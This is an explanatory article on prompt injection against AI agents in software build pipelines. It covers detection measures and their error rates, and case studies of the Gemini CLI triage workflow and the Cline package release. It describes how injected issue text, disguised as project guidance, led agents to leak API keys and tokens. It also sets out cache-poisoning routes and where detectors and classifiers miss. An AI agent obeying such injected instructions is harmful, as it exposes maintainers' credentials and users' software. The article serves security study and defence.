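# Prompt injection against AI agents in software pipelines, and how its detection is tested

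## Agents in build pipelines, injected instructions and the measures of detection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever deployed the software. When a model only drafts text for a person to read, the harm is usually limited to a bad draft. An agent, which is a language model that can call tools such as a command shell, can do more damage. Software teams now use agents to sort bug reports, review code changes and repair failing tests inside the automated pipelines that build and release their programs. These agents read text from strangers while holding credentials, so a hostile bug report can lead to a stolen key or a tampered release.

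### From an issue to an action

A pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), is a series of automated steps that build, test, review and release a program when something changes in its repository (the shared store of its code and discussions). GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's public repositories, runs pipelines through its GitHub Actions service. Each run begins with an event, which GitHub defines as a specific activity in the repository, such as opening an issue (a bug report or a request) or proposing a code change in a pull request. A file in the repository, called the workflow, specifies which events start which steps and what permissions those steps have.

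In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trace a simplified case from the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a workflow labels new issues automatically. When a stranger opens an issue, the workflow starts on a runner, a fresh machine supplied by GitHub. The workflow builds a prompt from the maintainers' request for suitable labels and the issue's title and body. The agent reads the prompt and returns a list of labels, which a short script attaches to the issue. The stranger has no right to change the project's code or settings, but their text enters the agent's prompt and, through the agent's answer, may influence what the script does with the repository's permissions.

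A wrong label does little damage, but other workflows let the agent edit files, run shell commands or open pull requests. The harm it can do in those workflows depends on its credentials. GitHub creates a temporary access token at the start of each job, a group of steps that share one runner. The token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. This limits later use of a stolen token but does not stop an agent from misusing it during the job. Maintainers usually also add longer-lived secrets, including the model's API key and sometimes keys for a cloud account or for publishing packages.

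Whether an outsider's event comes with these credentials depends on its type. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. For an ordinary pull request event from a fork, GitHub issues a read-only token and withholds the other secrets, because the workflow file comes from the outsider's version of the code. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains a variant that takes the workflow file from the project's main branch and therefore receives the secrets and a token that can write. GitHub grants this access on the assumption that only trusted code will run, but text that is never executed as code can still steer an agent. GitHub has introduced a default policy that blocks this variant in public repositories without a policy of their own, with enforcement set for 2 December 2026 in repositories already relying on the default. The policy does not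 cover workflows triggered by issues or comments, and these can also hold secrets.

Some agents have their own check on who can trigger them. GMO Flatt Security, a security company, points out that the Claude Code Action, a ready-made component that lets a workflow call Anthropic's coding agent, by default runs only for users with write access to the repository. A project that wants an agent to handle strangers' issues has to loosen such a check, and the Codex labelling workflow does so with a setting that admits every user.

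These components are widely used. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that reference the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these workflows will let only maintainers trigger the agent and some may never run, so strangers can reach fewer agents than these counts, but the search does not show how many fewer.

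Microsoft (2026) describes the same design across vendors' products. An event supplies context, some of it from untrusted users. The software embeds this context in a prompt and acts on the model's output, and it runs on a machine with access to secrets and tools. Microsoft's researchers began their work after seeing injection attempts against several vendors' workflows in public repositories.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore the stranger

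In a direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the hostile text as the system's user. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that someone else asked the model to process, such as a web page, a file, an issue or the output of a tool. Attacks on pipelines are mostly indirect. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison popularised it, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. Prompt injection makes a model act against the person it is working for, whereas in jailbreaking a user persuades a model to ignore its maker's safety rules.

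Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data never runs as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. As Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments from which a model computes its next output. Software can mark where the operator's text ends and the issue begins, and developers can train a model to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model usually, but not always, weights the text as it was trained to.

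An agent that repairs bugs cannot do its job if it disregards every instruction outside the operator's part of the prompt. A good bug report contains instructions, such as to install a particular version, run a test or look at the third line of the output, and the agent has to act on some of them. An instruction is hostile if the maintainers would not want it followed, and its position in the prompt is not enough to determine that.

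The location of text can also mislead an agent. The agent's software assigns each piece of text a trust level, treating it as an instruction from the operator, a message from the user or mere data. Coding agents load files with names such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md as standing guidance for a project and give them the operator's trust level. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a stranger's pull request can contain such a file. The runner then fetches the proposed version of the code, the software loads the file as guidance, and the agent reviews the stranger's change under the stranger's own instructions. By then, the model cannot distinguish the file from one the owners wrote. Training the model to distrust the text of issues does not prevent this attack.

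The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent has access to. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating with the outside. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch a secret and send it out. If any one is missing, this theft fails. A pipeline agent tends to have all three from the start, as in the issue workflow of Google's Gemini CLI, where researchers found a flaw in 2025. The secrets are on the runner, and the untrusted content is the issue. The agent can send the secrets out by posting a comment under a public issue, even without general internet access.

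Theft is not the only danger in a pipeline. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which a workflow may combine at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems or secrets, and changing state or communicating externally. The last item is broader than Willison's and fits pipelines better, because an agent can approve a bad change without sending data anywhere. Microsoft describes an attempt on a copy of a documentation project in which an issue led an agent to prepare a pull request that added a hidden script to a page. If someone had merged it, the script would have stolen the login sessions of the site's visitors. The agent needed only permission to propose a change, not access to a secret, so even two of the three capabilities can be too many if nobody checks the agent's output.

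### Where detection can sit

A workflow scanner checks workflow files before anything runs and reports the paths by which untrusted text could reach an agent. TaintAWI, a scanner by Wang and colleagues, would follow the issue's title and body into the prompt of the labelling workflow, and then follow the agent's answer into the script that applies the labels. A maintainer can act on such a report before an attack occurs, but a scanner cannot establish whether a given model would follow instructions injected in a given text. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers describe an agent's task in ordinary language and GitHub's software compiles the description into a workflow. The compile step can run three security scanners on the result, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*.

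The next opportunity for detection is before a text reaches the agent, when a detector can check whether an issue, a file or a tool's output contains an injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes such a detector in a coding agent that developers run themselves. It scans file contents, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds a warning and lets the text through. GitHub's system cleans issue text at the same point. It converts HTML tags, strips control characters, removes links to unapproved domains and cuts off very long texts. It does this to every issue without judging whether the issue contains an injection. This removes some ways to hide an instruction, but an instruction in plain English still reaches the agent intact.

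Detection can also take place when the agent tries to act. In Anthropic's auto mode, another classifier checks the riskier tool calls before they execute. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Injected text therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot sway its decision. However, the classifier also loses some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number properly or invented it.

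GitHub runs its check even later, after the agent has proposed its changes. The agent has read-only permissions, and its proposed changes go into storage. A separate job then uses a second model to check them for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, the threats listed in GitHub's *Threat Detection*. If the model finds any, the workflow stops before writing anything to the repository. The second model receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does, including the full proposed code. Its input also includes text written by a possibly compromised agent, so an attacker's words could in principle reach the detector too.

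Detecting an injection, resisting it and limiting its damage are different things. A detector judges whether an item contains an injection. An agent that resists an injection reads the hostile text and carries on with its proper task, often without anyone learning of the attack. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that limits the damage, designed on the assumption that the agent will try to read, write and communicate where it should not. The system keeps access tokens in a proxy outside the agent's reach, restricts the internet domains the agent can contact, and lets a separate job apply only the kinds of change that the maintainers declared in advance. These barriers work whether or not anyone notices the injection.

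Interpreting a failed attack in a test requires knowing what stopped it. Suppose an agent reads an injected instruction to send a key to a website, and the key never arrives. A detector may have blocked the instruction, the model may have ignored it, or a firewall may have dropped the connection. If it was the firewall, the same agent would leak the key in a project without one.

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he argues that 95% is a failing grade in web security. This is a strong objection to relying on a detector alone, since an attacker who fails can usually try again with different wording. The objection is weaker when the detector is one of several barriers. Anthropic defends its design on this basis, because an injection has to get past the scan of incoming text and then produce an action that a classifier that does not see that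 text will allow. Whether the two layers fail independently has to be measured, and Anthropic gives error rates for the action classifier but not for the scan.

### Counting errors

In this invented example, a detector screens 1,050 texts before they reach an agent. Of these texts, 50 contain an injection and 1,000 are harmless. Statisticians call the table that sorts the outcomes a confusion matrix.

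| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 20 (false positives) | 980 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of injected texts that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Precision would fall if attacks were rarer, even with the same detector.

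Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 1,020 of 1,050, or 97%. This is little evidence of good detection, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Isbarov and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tried 69 attack routes in live pipelines, of which 14 succeeded, and tested how well three simulated environments would have predicted the outcomes. AgentDojo identified 4 of the 14 working attacks and raised 8 false alarms, for an accuracy of 73.9%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 but had a higher accuracy of 79.7%.

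Most detectors score each text, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. The table shows results for only one threshold. With a higher threshold, the same detector might catch 32 attacks and flag only 10 harmless texts, while with a lower one it might catch 47 and flag 100. The best choice depends on the project. One that receives 200 harmless issues and comments a day would get about two false alarms daily at the higher threshold and twenty at the lower one, and its maintainers probably wouldn't keep reading twenty a day.

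Anthropic's figures for its action classifier show the same trade-off between false alarms and misses in a working product. A fast first filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% (from about 850 calls to 40) but raised misses to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

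The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those cases also involved overeager agents, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well the classifier stops an agent following injected instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, reports a much higher miss rate. It used 128 prompts with deliberately ambiguous authorisation, and much of the difference came from file edits, which auto mode allows without review inside the project's folder. Both results can be true because a detector's error rate depends on the data used to test it.

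Researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves through its whole range. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen injected text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every injected text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

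The invented detector has a high area under the curve, about 0.95 when straight lines join its three settings and the two corners of the plot, but at the strict setting, where it flags 1% of harmless texts, it misses 18 attacks in 50. Most of the area comes from thresholds with false-positive rates above 10%, which would be practical in few pipelines. For this reason, some tests report the TPR at a fixed FPR. The tester sets the threshold to flag, say, 1% of harmless texts, then counts the attacks caught, here 32 of 50, or 64%. This requires many harmless examples, because with only a hundred, a 1% rate depends on a single text.

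Detectors can be compared on these measures only when they classify the same items. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, and a classifier of issue text with the same rate would interrupt a project at different moments. A workflow scanner classifies paths through a file. Testers can calculate its precision by checking each report by hand, but its true-positive rate is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws it missed.

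Agents need other measures. One is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. It measures the agent's whole setup, including its model, software, permissions and any defences. Some testers count every attempt and others count scenarios, each of which they may run several times, so the same trial can yield different percentages. A low ASR is not enough by itself, since an agent that refuses all work has an ASR of zero. Careful tests therefore also report utility, the share of harmless tasks that the agent still completes. When Isbarov and colleagues applied their strictest combination of defences, successful attacks fell from nine of nine to none, but completed harmless review tasks also fell, from five of five to three.

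A detector's figures are not enough to determine the attack success rate (ASR), which also depends on which attacks the detector misses. Suppose that an agent without a detector would obey 10 of the 50 injected texts, an ASR of 20%. The invented detector withholds everything it flags, but misses 10 of the 50. If the agent would have ignored all 10 anyway, the ASR drops to zero. If they are the same 10 that the agent obeys, the ASR stays at 20%, even though the detector catches 80% of the attacks. With a fixed list of old attacks, the overlap between the texts the detector misses and those the agent obeys is a matter of chance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence and looks for texts that both get past the detector and work on the agent.

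## Google's Gemini CLI issue workflow, 2025

Google develops Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, in the public repository gemini-cli. In 2025 the maintainers had the agent triage new issues there by reading and sorting them. Aikido Security, a security scanning company, found that a stranger could use this workflow to extract credentials, and reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities. In December 2025 Aikido published the case under the name PromptPwnd, as one example of a pattern it had seen in workflows built on several vendors' tools.

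### From a bug report to the keys

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow that copied the title and body of each new issue into the model's prompt. The agent that read this prompt had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Its few tools let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues. None of these tools contacts an outside server, but an agent can publish a secret by editing a public issue.

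Aikido's test issue opened with an ordinary complaint about a broken button. The rest of the text was disguised as an addition to GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file, and told the agent to write its API key and GitHub token into the issue. The agent added both to the issue's body. Daelman adds that the same approach could have leaked the cloud token.

The stranger put text in the body of an issue and presented it as project guidance, and the model followed it. The agent's software did not load a file from the stranger, unlike in the instruction-file attacks that Isbarov and colleagues describe.

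### Why the existing protection failed

Google's workflow had a protection against hostile issue text, but it was designed for script injection, an older attack. Many workflow steps are short shell scripts, which often need details of the event that triggered the workflow, such as an issue's title. GitHub lets a script include a placeholder for the title, which it replaces with the real title before the shell runs the script. If the title contains a command, the command becomes part of the script.

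The usual remedy is to put the title in an environment variable, a named value that the runner keeps outside the script. The script contains only the variable's name. When the script runs, the shell looks up the value and treats it as text, so a command in the title is not executed. Google's workflow passed both the title and the body this way.

That kept the shell from executing the issue text, but the model still received all of it. The fix relies on the shell's fixed boundary between code and data, and a prompt has no such boundary.

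A campaign in September 2026 relied on script injection alone. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's 29 October report on findings by the security company Radware. Radware counted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, including those of the security scanner Trivy and GitHub's documentation. Of these, 77 appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September and the other six in the next two minutes. They came from 74 accounts, many with genuine development histories, and Radware suspects that one person had taken over the accounts.

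Each post hid a shell command in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but keeps in the raw text that a workflow receives. The command gathered the runner's environment variables, which often include secrets, and tried to send them to the attacker's server. Radware's researchers found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but these payloads targeted the shell and needed no AI. The researchers found evidence in the logs of real runs that the command had executed in two cases. They could not determine whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code.

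Script injection is predictable. A suitable command runs if the workflow pastes issue text into a script, but not if it passes the text safely through an environment variable. A maintainer can fix the flaw by rewriting a few lines. Prompt injection is less reliable for the attacker because the model may ignore the text, but it needs no shell syntax, and no rewriting of the prompt is certain to stop it. Aikido's plain English succeeded at a step that Google had protected against script injection, where Radware's commands would have failed.

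Some workflows combine the two flaws. If a later step pastes the model's answer into a shell script, an attacker can use the issue to influence what the shell runs. Daelman therefore advises maintainers to treat a model's output as untrusted code.

Organisations are also adding AI agents to pipelines where older workflow vulnerabilities are still common. Datadog Security Labs found in 2026 that 38% of organisations had a workflow vulnerable to script injection or dangerous triggers. It also describes hackerbot-claw, a campaign in which the attacker used AI to exploit the way ordinary workflow code handled untrusted input. The attacker ran code in more than half of the targeted repositories.

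### What Aikido demonstrated

Aikido ran its test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and never obtained a valid Google token. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Because the copy used the same workflow, the test is good evidence that the agent could obey an injected issue in this configuration, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked the real repository. Daelman also doesn't say how many attempts Aikido made, so the result can't be used to calculate an attack success rate or to compare Gemini's resistance with that of other models.

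Aikido's wider claims have less support. It counts at least five Fortune 500 companies as affected by the pattern, but it doesn't name them or explain what it means by affected. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some of those required a collaborator's permissions. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with other companies on fixes. This is normal while flaws are still open, but it prevents outsiders from checking the figure.

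Daelman describes the work in one passage as the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline, and in another as "one of the first verified instances". eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, dated 4 December 2025, repeated the first claim. The second fits the evidence better, because the workflow was real but the theft was staged. A later attack reached actual users with the Cline package release of February 2026.

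### The same repository in April 2026

Lisichkin (2026) reports in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that Pillar Security, another company that sells workflow scanning, found the repaired gemini-cli triage workflow exploitable again the following April. By then the workflow withheld the GitHub token from the agent's step, and a comment in the file gave untrusted input as the reason. But an earlier step, which fetched the repository's code, had saved the same token to a file on the runner that the agent could read.

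The workflow ran Gemini CLI in a mode that approved every tool call automatically and ignored the list of permitted tools. An injected agent could therefore run commands that were not on the list and send the token to an outside server. An attacker could not use the token to change the project's code directly, but could use it to start a second workflow that had this permission and let the caller choose which version of the code to run. By opening an issue, an attacker could thus have altered the main branch, from which Google ships the program to its users.

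Pillar tested the path in two parts. On Draco, another Google project with the same triage workflow, its researchers used prompt injection on the live agent, which published a real Gemini API key and cloud identity credentials in a public issue. They blanked the issue at once and told Google. To test the rest of the path, they copied the two gemini-cli workflows into their own organisation and loosened the triage agent's instructions. This second test shows what a thief could do with the stolen token, but not how often the agent would obey an attacker under Google's original instructions. The Draco leak shows that a live Google agent did so at least once, although Lisichkin says the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name.

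Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on 17 April. A week later it released a version of Gemini CLI that enforces the tool list even when approval is automatic. Enforcement would have blocked the unlisted commands in Pillar's test, but it would not have stopped Aikido's 2025 test, which leaked the keys through the permitted issue-editing tool.

Daelman's first recommendation, to deny agents the tools that write to issues and pull requests, deals with that channel directly. It suits triage well, because the agent can return a label for a separate script to apply, as in the Codex workflow that Wang and colleagues traced. However, Lisichkin points out that an agent can also leak a secret by printing it to a public run log. Daelman's advice to keep untrusted text out of prompts is harder to follow in triage, because the agent's job is to read text from strangers. Lisichkin would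 instead keep secrets where the agent cannot reach them, because removing a token from the agent's environment leaves any copies on disk or in the memory of other processes.

### Settings that open similar paths

Daelman found similar risks in workflows built on other vendors' components, though most arise only if a maintainer changes a default setting. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* notes that in the Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action, that default is a check for write access, which applies to apps and bots as well as people.

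One setting in the Claude Code Action lets users without write access trigger the workflow, and a wildcard value lets everyone do so. Daelman calls this extremely dangerous and says that an attacker who can trigger such a workflow can "almost always" obtain a privileged GitHub token. Aikido gives no number of trials to support "almost always". The attack can work even if the workflow doesn't put the issue's text in the prompt, because Claude may fetch the text with its own tools.

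Codex becomes vulnerable in the way Daelman describes only if the maintainer both admits all users and changes the safety strategy, a setting that by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. A project that only wants to label strangers' issues can admit all users and keep the default safety strategy.

GitHub's AI Inference component is a simpler case, since it mainly sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. An optional setting connects the model to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to tools. This makes the component close to an agent, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can then act on the repository through privileged tokens.

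Keeping the defaults reduces the number of people who can attack, but the components can still have flaws. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Prompt Injection in GitHub Actions* that a researcher at GMO Flatt Security showed in June 2026 that a single malicious issue could compromise any public repository running the Claude Code Action. Anthropic had fixed the flaw within four days of learning of it.

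### What the published rules look for

Along with its findings, Aikido released rules for Opengrep, an open-source program that searches code for specified patterns. Maintainers can run the rules on their workflow files to find the pattern Daelman describes, in which text from an outsider enters the prompt of an agent that has privileged tools. Daelman lists four signs of risk: a known AI component; a prompt that contains an issue title, pull request description or commit message; access to powerful credentials; and tools that can run commands or publish to GitHub.

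Such a rule has to distinguish text that a stranger can write from values that GitHub sets. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, which documents a similar check in a different scanner, treats discussion titles and commit messages as untrusted. The check does not flag the issue number or repository name, because an attacker cannot put an instruction in either.

In Google's workflow, the prompt contained the names of environment variables, and the issue's title and body appeared only where the workflow file defined those variables. A rule that searched the prompt alone for issue fields would have missed the flaw, so a scanner has to trace the text from the variable definitions to the prompt. Claude workflows in which the agent fetches the issue itself are even harder to scan, because the file may contain no untrusted field to trace. A scanner could flag the setting that admits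 every user, but it would be reporting a risky permission without having found the path that untrusted text takes to the agent.

Aikido has a commercial interest in maintainers taking the problem seriously. Its post recommends its own product as the first way to check a repository, ahead of the free rules, although the product's free version also includes the check. The rules are public, so others can test them independently. Daelman gives no precision or true-positive rate for them, but Wang and colleagues measured their performance in later work on TaintAWI.

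## The Cline package release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, within weeks of Aikido's PromptPwnd post, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to answer new issues. The agent's workflow matched the pattern Aikido had described, and it shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

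### From the triage workflow to the package

Most of the dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and from *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw. The 28 January entry comes from Michael Bargury's forensic report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI triage workflow. |
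| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email. |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's repository and closes it about five minutes later. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the triage workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token. |
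| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan forwards the message to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all earlier tokens. |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the surviving token. |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline releases a clean version, 2.4.0. It marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revokes the token. |

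Between the private and public reports, Khan wrote to a Cline developer, messaged the chief executive and emailed the company again, but received only a ticket number. Cline accepts that it did not deal with the report until Khan went public.

The unauthorised version contained the same program as the previous release, byte for byte, and added only a new version number and an instruction to install a second package, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions.

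*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the downloads of version 2.3.0 at about 4,000, which is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Build machines and registry mirrors also download packages, so the number of downloads is not the number of installations, and nobody has published a count of the machines that received OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Khan's figure of five million installs indicates how many people an attack on the editor extension could have reached.

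Likhith and Plate disagree about how serious this was. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold because it runs a background service that survives restarts and can execute commands. Plate found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and writes that the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's finding is about this release, while Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once it is fully set up, so the actual harm was probably low. In *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Snyk advises affected users to replace any credentials on the machine, which Plate considers unnecessary.

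The official advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, calls the event an unauthorised publication and rates its severity as low. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind "is as high as it gets". The low rating fits what the package did, but not what the thief could have done with the token, which was to send any code to everyone who installed the program. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, lists what happened separately from what could have happened.

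### How a triage job reached the release job

Build jobs need the same third-party libraries on every run, so GitHub lets them save the files in a cache and restore them next time. Each cache entry has a key. Cline's nightly release job computed its keys from the runner's operating system and a file listing the exact library versions, then restored the files if the cache held an entry with a matching key. The same job held the tokens for publishing Cline.

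Cline had limited the triage job's access. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but could not push code, and the only other secret the job received was the key for Anthropic's model. However, the token's permissions did not control access to the cache. Khan explains that any workflow running on a repository's default branch could read and write the shared cache, even if the workflow file never mentioned caching. An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could therefore use a technique called cache poisoning, leaving altered library files in the cache for the release job to restore and run.

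An attacker could not directly replace a cache entry, because GitHub doesn't allow existing entries to be overwritten and the triage job lacked permission to delete them. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could overfill the cache, wait for GitHub to discard the genuine entries and store altered ones under the same keys. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing it immediately, which Khan says made poisoning much easier because an attacker could do everything within a single run.

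The release job's tokens were meant for nightly builds, but they could also publish regular releases. An npm token of this kind applies to a package, and Cline published its nightly and regular versions under one package name. The two editor extension stores tie tokens to the publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions. Cline told Khan that maintainers had to approve production releases, but that rule protected only the production workflow. Someone who stole a nightly token could bypass that workflow and publish directly to the registry.

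### The evidence that an injection started it

Cline's post-mortem says an attacker could carry out the injection, but not that anyone did. Khan saw signs of a poisoned cache in the nightly jobs and called the triage workflow "the most obvious path", but was not certain it was the one used. Bargury is more certain. An early post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, treats the January issue as the confirmed entry point.

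The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered its title from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site. The title contained an injection modelled on one that Khan had tried in a test copy of Cline's repository. Khan confirmed that this copy had been public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found the technique there. GH Archive does not show what the agent did in response to the issue, and Bargury could not recover the script that the injection was meant to run.

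The surrounding evidence still makes Bargury's account likely. Khan had tested the workflow in the copy with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, and the agent obeyed in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The nightly jobs began failing three days after the issue and showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released publicly. The secrets held by those jobs included the token used to publish version 2.3.0, and no account describes another way an outsider could have obtained it.

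Isbarov and colleagues place the Cline attack among injections that reach the model at the trust level of a user message, and say that frontier models increasingly resist these. Khan's result also qualifies that observation. The model in Cline's workflow was only a month old when the maintainers deployed it, yet Khan saw no resistance.

Some published dates need correcting. Bargury dates the compromise of the publishing credentials to 03:51 UTC on 28 January, the minute the issue appeared. On the attack path Bargury describes, the theft could not happen until a release job restored the poisoned cache, and the next scheduled one was about 22 hours away. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. By then Cline had removed both the triage workflow and the caching in its release jobs, so the theft must have come earlier, and only the publication came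 eight days after the disclosure. This affects who bears responsibility, because Snyk's wording makes Khan's blog post look like the trigger. The issue appeared twelve days before the post, when Cline had already had the private report for almost four weeks.

Nobody has identified the person behind the account, whose name imitated that of GitHub's automation. Khan denies owning it. Bargury found that the account had also probed a test repository where the software company New Relic had invited researchers to look for flaws. He infers that the holder was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, and the harmless payload is consistent with that. But only the order of events connects the account with the anonymous email of 10 February or with the publication a week later. Khan says only that the publisher was "presumably" the person who had exploited the flaw.

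### What the injection contributed

The prompt injection in the January issue led Cline's agent to run a stranger's commands on Cline's runner. This was possible because Cline's settings let any GitHub user trigger the agent and gave the agent a command shell. Cline concluded that this was equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

Khan and Snyk both reproduce the workflow's configuration, which passes the issue title to the Claude Code Action as part of a prompt. On this evidence, the attack depended on the model following instructions in the title. Bargury's report instead reconstructs the workflow with the title inside a shell command, which would have left it open to ordinary script injection.

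The attack depended as much on ordinary weaknesses as on the prompt injection. Without the shared cache, the attacker would have gained an API key and the ability to edit issues, but no publishing token. If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the attacker could not have used it on the 17th. Because the attack needed all of these failures, it makes no sense to assign the injection a percentage of the blame.

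An attacker could have replaced some links in the attack chain more easily than others. The ways to poison a cache named in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) include script injection and pull requests that trick a privileged workflow into running their code. Snyk compares the Cline case to the December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics project, in which attackers used a misconfigured pull request trigger to put malicious packages on PyPI, the Python registry. That attack did not involve a model. In Cline's repository, the agent gave anyone with a GitHub account a way in, and the older weaknesses determined how far an intruder could go from there.

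### Where the chain could have broken

None of the accounts mentions a detector that screened issue titles before Cline's agent read them. One could have stopped the attack at the start, because the triage job would have had no reason to touch the cache if the agent had never received the title. Snyk is right, though, that a prompt injection scanner "won't catch cache poisoning" itself. It is also unclear whether a detector would have flagged the title, which mentioned a performance problem and asked the reader to install a helper package first, as an honest bug report might.

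A check on the agent's actions would have had the same difficulty, because coding agents routinely install packages. The hostile commands were in a script that runs automatically during installation, so, as Khan points out, the model had no chance to inspect them.

A workflow scanner was more likely to catch the problem, because the dangerous settings were in the file from its first day and Aikido had already released free rules for this pattern. No account mentions whether Cline ran one. The available scanners covered only parts of the chain. GitHub documents a rule for its code-analysis tool CodeQL that looks for injected code able to poison a cache, but the rule would probably not have matched, because a title pasted into a prompt is not code. TaintAWI, which Wang and colleagues published after the incident, does not cover cache poisoning. It could have reported the triage workflow but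 not its link to the release job, and a maintainer who saw how little the triage token could do might have set the report aside.

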